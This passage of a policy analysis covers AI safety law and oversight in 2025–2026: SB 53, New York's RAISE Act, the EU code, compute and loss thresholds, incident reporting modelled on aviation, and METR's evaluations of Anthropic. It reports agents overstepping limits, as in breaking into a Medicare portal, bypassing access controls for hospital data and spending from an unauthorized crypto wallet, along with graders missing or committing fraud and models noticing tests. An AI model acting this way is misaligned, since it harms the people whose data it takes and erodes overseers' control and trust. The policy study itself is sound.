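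The companies do well on the part of Karnofsky's test about what they learned. Anthropic in particular can usually point to an ambiguity, a missed deadline or a misplaced incentive. They do less well on tightening rules in ways that hurt them. Most of the stricter changes require a company to publish or explain more, which hurts much less than delaying a model. The best exception is the burden of proof Anthropic accepted in 2024, which led it to build and run expensive filters for a model that may not have needed them.

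The delays of November 2026 could become another exception. They set Anthropic back in a close race, but they are not yet rules, so the company can abandon them without amending its policy. Amodei says he hopes to formalize the steps over time. If Anthropic writes the higher standard for training into its policy while its rivals have nothing similar, it will have used what it learned to tighten a rule that slows it down.

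## What happened when early frameworks were written into law

Anthropic's delays of November 2026 are voluntary, but some of its other practices have become legal duties. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all drew on company frameworks in 2025.

### What the laws copied and what they left out

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The leading companies' frameworks already covered most of this.

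California's law leaves it to each company to set capability thresholds, choose safeguards and decide whether to hold back a model. The law therefore left out the most demanding part of Anthropic's early framework, the promise to stop under certain conditions, which Anthropic later dropped.

SB 53 is also milder than the vetoed SB 1047. The law firm ZwillGen lists requirements that SB 53 dropped, including annual outside audits, safety procedures before training begins and the ability to shut a model down completely. But SB 53 adds some things that voluntary policies lack. Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025) explains that the law protects whistleblowers, makes developers report serious incidents to the state, and provides for civil penalties that only the Attorney General can seek. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Critics of the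 industry also helped shape the bill. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis, names three advocacy groups as the bill's source.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, at first went further than California's law. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought most of the text close to California's. New York kept some additions, including an oversight office within its financial regulator.

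Critics had feared that lawmakers would use weak company frameworks as their reference point, but in this case the reference point for a stricter bill was California's mild law. Industry lobbying and President Trump's opposition to state AI laws also pushed toward a weaker bill, so California's example may not have been decisive.

The EU's code requires more of companies, although signing it is voluntary and its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories must write a framework with tiers of risk, as companies already did, but must also state in advance which risks they will accept. They must examine four kinds of danger, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's framework leaves out. They must have outside evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

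In 2023, Siméon Campos found that the company policies did not state how much risk was acceptable. The code fills part of that gap, but each company still chooses its own limit, subject to review by EU officials. Meta declined to sign the code.

### Anthropic's second framework

When a company's own policy becomes enforceable, the company has a new reason to be careful about what it promises. Promising more than the law requires brings no legal protection and could lead to a penalty if the company falls short, so the legally safest framework describes only what the company is sure it will do.

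Anthropic has dealt with this by keeping two documents. Williams and Freund note that it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which California does not enforce.

Despite the timing, fear of SB 53 was probably not why Anthropic dropped its promise. Karnofsky began pressing for the rewrite seven months before Newsom signed the law, and his reasons had little to do with legal liability. The compliance framework is also broader than the voluntary policy in one respect, because it still covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons.

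A company with two frameworks can set ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it misses one. But the public may judge the company by the ambitious framework, while the state can enforce only the cautious one. Voluntary and legally required reporting differ less. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic's voluntary risk reports contain roughly what SB 53 and the EU code expect companies to tell officials.

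Voluntary policies are also subject to some legal limits. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a developer could make such a statement in any document, including a voluntary policy.

### The accusations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that under the company's framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, as *Fortune* reported that month.

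The dispute shows a weakness in requiring companies to follow rules they write themselves. OpenAI wrote the sentence and could also say what it had meant. A court might reject such an explanation, but vague rules make violations harder to prove.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public, partly by disclosing only 27 of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit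 seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The older laws give the state remedies beyond SB 53's penalties. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits. If he wins on the deception claim, companies will have a reason to be careful about voluntary promises as well as statutory ones, and they could respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer.

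California has apparently not yet penalized anyone under SB 53. The California Attorney General's office is monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

### How a placeholder became law

SB 53 applies only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models above it. The threshold was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, which the department never did in final form.

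President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but other measures had already used its threshold. These included SB 1047 in 2024 and the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden export rule that the Trump administration also abandoned (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). SB 53 and the RAISE Act then adopted the threshold, so it outlasted the order that introduced it, as export-grade encryption had outlasted its own rule. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives California's definition, which repeats the executive order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations."

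Legislators had sensible reasons to use a compute threshold. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and in 2023 only a few rich companies could approach 10^26 operations. At that time, pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of the computing power, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a more capable model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

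*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that a fixed compute threshold would gradually lose its connection to risk, because better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. For example, if training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 three years later.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably fewer. One of Anthropic's founders clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, in a post cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

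### Which duties a smaller training run avoids

Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. Many of the law's duties apply only to the models that cross the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure covers most of its 2026 models, so others may be above the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that these include the Mythos and Fable models.

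| Duty under SB 53 | Does it cover a model below 10^26 at a company that has another model above it? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | The company needs a framework, but can leave this model out |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Not for this model, though statements about the framework must be accurate |
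| Protect whistleblowers | Probably, because the protection belongs to the company's staff |

The count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an earlier model, so a series of upgrades could eventually exceed the threshold. It is less clear whether the law counts computing power used to make synthetic training data, or to train a larger model that teaches a smaller one. Epoch AI points out that current rules often leave out these uses.

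A company that kept every model below 10^26 would avoid all these duties, however much it earned. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could eventually stay at the frontier this way. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might become dangerous and need another law, but it did not mention that leading models might fall below the threshold.

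The gap is smaller in Europe. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and officials can add models trained with less compute on other grounds. RAISE uses the same threshold as California.

So far the gap has probably done little harm, because Anthropic's voluntary policy requires risk reports to cover all its public models. A less cooperative company could publish nothing about an equally capable model. The episode also suggests that using a rule may not reveal its flaws. Nothing visibly failed when a model fell below 10^26, and outsiders learned how common this was only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25.

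### Pretraining loss as the next single number

Two weeks before Kaplan's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies track another measure, pretraining loss. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

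On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40 to 47 percent.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits," based on loss and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Such limits could matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, its released models would reach 0.70 in about five months, and an unreleased model had already reached 0.732 in November.

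Loss reflects improvements in training efficiency that a compute threshold misses, because a more efficient method lowers the loss even if it uses no more computing power. But loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. This is Kaplan's main objection, and 机器之心 gives the figures behind it. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests.

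| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Compute thresholds became less reliable as progress came to depend more on efficiency, and a loss limit would already be unreliable for a similar reason.

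Kaplan also expects companies to distort the measure. A developer could change the last phase of pretraining so that the loss looked worse without harming the finished product. The developer would lose little by doing this, since customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. Making a model look worse on a broad set of tests is harder, because the company would have to weaken its product or lie about the results.

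His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies toward smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models that went through the same later training, the larger ones misbehaved less, with the average misbehavior score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. He also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

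Companies would also need a common way to measure loss. Anthropic's first Claude model had a loss of 0.313 on the company's own data in 2023, which taken at face value would be far past Pachocki's limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies use different data. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) points out that the companies also divide text into tokens differently. Scoring every model on the same text and averaging per character would remove much of the difference.

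Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to AI research. This seems a better basis for a limit, though it would be harder to write into a statute, and his company compiles the index he favors. The choice of measure also matters more here than it did in SB 53, because a developer that crossed a loss limit would have to stop, rather than just do more paperwork as it does after crossing 10^26 operations. Companies would therefore have a much stronger reason to manipulate the measure.

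### The White House Accord

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connected the loss proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that discussing perplexity, a quantity derived from loss, could further those goals.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This voluntary accord may lead to outside audits, a safeguard that California's legislators gave up and that SB 53 does not require.

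Supporters of this approach can argue that it reaches the main American developers within months and that the parties can correct the standards without a vote in Congress. Opponents can argue that a company can leave and a later president can lose interest. The standards could still outlast the Accord because legislators will be able to copy them, as with the 10^26 threshold, including any parts the drafters meant to be temporary.

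### The fight over a national law

Amodei proposes that Congress go further and pass a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of development.

A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public in October. It would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent risk of catastrophe. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, so they may be starting to spread too.

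Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They had some reason to be surprised, since in June Anthropic had called for governments to have the power to block risky models. Anthropic admitted that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

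The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that it covers too many companies and would eventually include most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he added on November 30 that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 operations.

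Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed cutoff. But Sacks has a point about smaller companies. Kumar and Manning estimated in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to exclude models that are no longer remarkable would also exclude remarkable models that were trained efficiently. Adding a revenue condition like California's would exempt most start-ups but not a company like Anthropic.

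Supporters of preemption can point out that this bill would cover models that California's law misses. Opponents reply that states would lose the power to act when the new threshold goes out of date. Both arguments are sound, so whether preemption is a good idea depends largely on which state laws the bill displaces and how easily Congress or an agency could later change the threshold.

### The rules Europe postponed

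The EU has shown that legislators can revise an AI law before its problems become entrenched. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready, so the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

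This is evidence against a simple form of lock-in, in which a law stays unchanged once it is passed. But the change was unusually easy in some ways, because companies were asking for it, many had not yet paid the full cost of complying, and a delay is less contentious than a repeal. Even so, it took the EU about eight months, and the amendment came into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

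## What early incident reports and outside evaluations have produced

Supporters of early oversight expect it to produce evidence and build institutions that can use it. American aviation has had a reporting system that does both for 50 years, which makes it a useful standard for judging the much newer reporting systems for AI.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. That October, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. The United pilots told their company, but airlines had no way to share such warnings with each other (NASA, 2021).

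The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the following May. But the FAA also punished pilots who broke its rules, and it recognized that this would make people less willing to trust the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to run the program. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

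Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA reports of hazards and near misses as well as actual failures. NASA removes anything that could identify the sender. It returns the part of the form with the sender's name, as proof that they reported, and then destroys the original.

The FAA also offers limited immunity. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their license if they report the violation within 10 days of committing it or learning of it. The violation must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The immunity rewards people for reporting mistakes that could have caused a crash but didn't.

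The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, by which time the total had passed two million. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible. It had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, or about one for every 278 reports.

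Most of the resulting changes are small. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Another alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. NASA cannot order such changes and depends on the airport or the FAA to make them.

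The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has had trouble keeping up with the number of reports it receives. InvestigateWest once reported that ASRS staff fully processed only 20 percent of them, and quoted the system's director as saying that funding had been flat since 1997. Even so, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Japan have set up similar systems.

Congress heard about the need for a national incident reporting system in 1958, but the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began only 18 years later, after a crash. It still shows what a reporting system needs, and AI developers and governments could have copied much of its design from the start.

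### What AI developers have to report

California, New York and the EU have each created a duty to report serious AI incidents, though New York's does not begin until January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted an AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay," and its code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it.

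| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers, and members of the public if they wish | Frontier developers | Developers of the most capable models |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office within the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
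| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary without names | A yearly report from the office | No regular summary required |

California defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they result in death or injury. The only near miss it clearly includes is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

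This definition left out the most prominent AI incident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this omission a mistake. The attack caused no known injuries, so in aviation terms it was a near miss, the kind of event ASRS was set up to collect.

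The EU code is broader in this respect because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

California follows the aviation design in separating the office that receives reports from the official who enforces the law. Developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a portal run by the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. In the EU, the AI Office both receives reports and supervises the companies that send them.

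None of these laws offers immunity like the FAA's. A developer can face a penalty for failing to report an incident the law covers, but it gains little by reporting any other, and the report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Its lawyers will probably advise it to read the definition of an incident narrowly and report nothing more.

Immunity would be harder to justify for a frontier developer than for a pilot, because a large company can afford a fine, while a pilot may lose their livelihood over an honest mistake. The company might also use immunity to avoid responsibility for a risk it took deliberately. A closer copy of ASRS would protect the individual engineer who reports a near miss. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but it does not give them a neutral body like NASA that collects their reports and publishes the lessons.

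Confidentiality is also harder to preserve in AI. NASA can publish a report about a wrong turn because thousands of pilots could have made it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers might identify the company from a brief description of what its model did. California may have to leave out the details that would help other developers avoid the same failure.

There are apparently no official incident figures yet. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists California's first incident summary as due on January 1, 2027, with a new one every January and no end date. The Attorney General must also produce a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, starting on the same day. If the first incident summary contains only a total, it will be hard to tell whether a low number means that little went wrong or that the definition of an incident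 excluded most of what did.

### What OpenAI chose to disclose

So far, the public has learned more from a company's voluntary disclosures than from any of these laws. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a page for cases of misbehavior by its agents. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by using websites or running code.) OpenAI published six reports on September 16 and promised to disclose such cases more systematically. Its disclosure policy covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

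By October 16 the page described 19 cases. Most happened in May or June, with the earliest in January and the latest on October 6. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of them. In one, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, followed by an argument that the funds were "effectively abandoned."

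The hospital case revealed a possible cause, which is that another AI model was grading the agent's work and did not consistently mark the unauthorized access as a problem. OpenAI uses grades like these in training, so a grader that misses cheating can teach later models to cheat. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had suggested in September that this was behind the attack on Hugging Face. In the October 6 case, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

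OpenAI responded by strengthening its security and grading. It also cut off models' live internet access during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such work. Other developers can check their own graders for the same fault. Microsoft published nothing comparable about Bing Chat in 2023.

OpenAI decides what to disclose. California's lawsuit alleges that the company has published at most about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished ones were milder.

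### Twelve weeks to report the Medicare breach

On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

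Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released in November:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date, after reviewing old records | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
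| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and other senior officials have been told | 92 |

Most of the delay, 54 days, came before OpenAI had documented the breach. Shortening that period would have required better monitoring. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, as the one in California's SB 53 does, would not have helped. OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell the agency. A 15-day deadline could have shortened that wait, but SB 53 would probably not have applied, since nobody was injured.

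The remaining delay was on the government's side. OpenAI wrote to a public tip address, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the message. A reporting rule works better when the recipient, like NASA since 1976, has named staff who expect the report and know what to do with it.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized OpenAI's response, as Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports.

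### Why a count of incidents says little

It is tempting to compare companies or years by the number of incidents, but the number depends on four things:

published cases = runs × chance of misbehavior per run × share detected × share published

Suppose a company's agents attempt tasks a billion times in a year, and one attempt in 10 million goes seriously wrong. That is 100 incidents. If the company detects 20 percent of them and publishes every one it detects, the public sees 20.

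The next year, the company makes two billion runs, reduces the failure rate to one in 40 million, and improves its monitoring so that it detects 80 percent. There are now 50 incidents and the public sees 40. The published count has doubled even though the company's agents are four times safer per run. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs," so 19 cases would be a very low rate if the company had found them all. But nobody outside the company knows how many it missed. The concentration of cases in May and June could mean that OpenAI's agents behaved worse then, or that its staff searched those months more thoroughly.

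Aviation reports have similar limits. Reports to ASRS fell 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, not because flying became safer. Even adjusted for the number of flights, the reports would be a poor measure of risk because people choose whether to send them. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating them as a statistically valid sample.

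Incident reports are therefore better at showing how something can fail than how often it does. The reports about OpenAI's graders are useful even if nobody knows the total number of incidents. But to know whether AI is becoming safer, governments would also need the number of runs and the share that each company monitors. California's yearly summary does not have to include either figure.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

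Incident reports describe failures after they happen, while outside evaluators are supposed to find dangers earlier. METR's work with Anthropic shows how outside evaluation has developed since 2025.

METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR worked from drafts and answers to its questions, and both organizations revised their documents as a result. A later review, published in May, was much more critical (METR, 2026). It found that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

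From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying that possibility at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. These estimates are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the benchmark-based estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also had no direct access to the unreleased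 models.

METR separately reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about this danger. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The comparison between the public and private versions of that report is probably the best evidence for outside review. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less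 than two."

This difference mattered because a doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The public statement was not false, but readers could not have known how close the company was to that threshold. METR's work may have contributed to Anthropic's announcement, five days later, that it had met the threshold.

The evaluators also seem to have learned something. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected such a large acceleration. Supporters of early oversight hoped that institutions would change their minds in this way after seeing better data.

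Anthropic's risk reports have persuaded at least one skeptic of their value, even without METR's help. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had been wrong to doubt their usefulness, because the company was revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose. The August report was 186 pages long. Anthropic also had one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, search internal messages and documents for anything the draft misrepresented or left out. Constantin reports that this took 24 minutes and that the model's review opened by acknowledging a conflict of interest. Such a check takes little effort, but it cannot replace an outside evaluator because the company trained the reviewer.

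### Evaluators who need the company's permission

The main objection to this kind of outside evaluation is that the developer controls it. Anthropic chose to give METR access, could decline individual requests for information, and had the right to remove non-public information from the published results. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

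An evaluator that relies on companies for access also has a reason to soften its criticism. If it criticizes a company too harshly, the company may not invite it back, and that company's rivals may refuse to let it in. Anthropic does not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models for the work. Other developers have provided similar access.

METR's record partly addresses this concern. Anthropic gave it more access after the highly critical review in May. The terms have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that entire review, although it redacted nothing. For the November work, METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence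 it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers, a reason critics of fast AI development should take seriously. But the same reason would justify redacting almost any detailed evidence about faster AI research, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic redacted more than it needed to. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

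How much a company hides seems to depend on the subject of the evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may have more reason to hide how quickly they can improve their models, because that is a more valuable commercial secret.

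Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible instead of only a verdict. She says that companies make claims too vague for anyone to verify, and that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for auditors to apply settled standards. Published evidence would let competitors copy safety methods that work and let outside scientists challenge the conclusions. It would also help people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. By her standard, METR's August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face did fairly well, and the November assessment fell well short.

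Anthropic is now making outside access more regular. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who work inside a company on these terms, often called embedded evaluators, can learn what to ask for, whereas an outsider who receives only a finished report may not know what is missing.

Working closely with a company's staff for months could also make evaluators more sympathetic to it. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which formed a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on that partnership, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's success.

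Voluntary access also means that outside evaluations cover some companies and not others. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its pilot risk assessments. The list does not include SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer. A company with poor safeguards has the most to lose from an evaluation and can decline one.

A legal right of access would address the objection more fully than better contracts can. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. A subpoena could obtain that one report, but regular inspections would require a government body with staff who can understand what they read.

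### Two government institutes

Britain has built such a staff, though it lacks the legal right of access. In June 2023 the country's technology department had one full-time specialist in frontier AI. The government had already promised £100 million for a task force, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and by the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models.

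In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. The institute kept testing models, and in 2026 they passed its tests very quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On December 1, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

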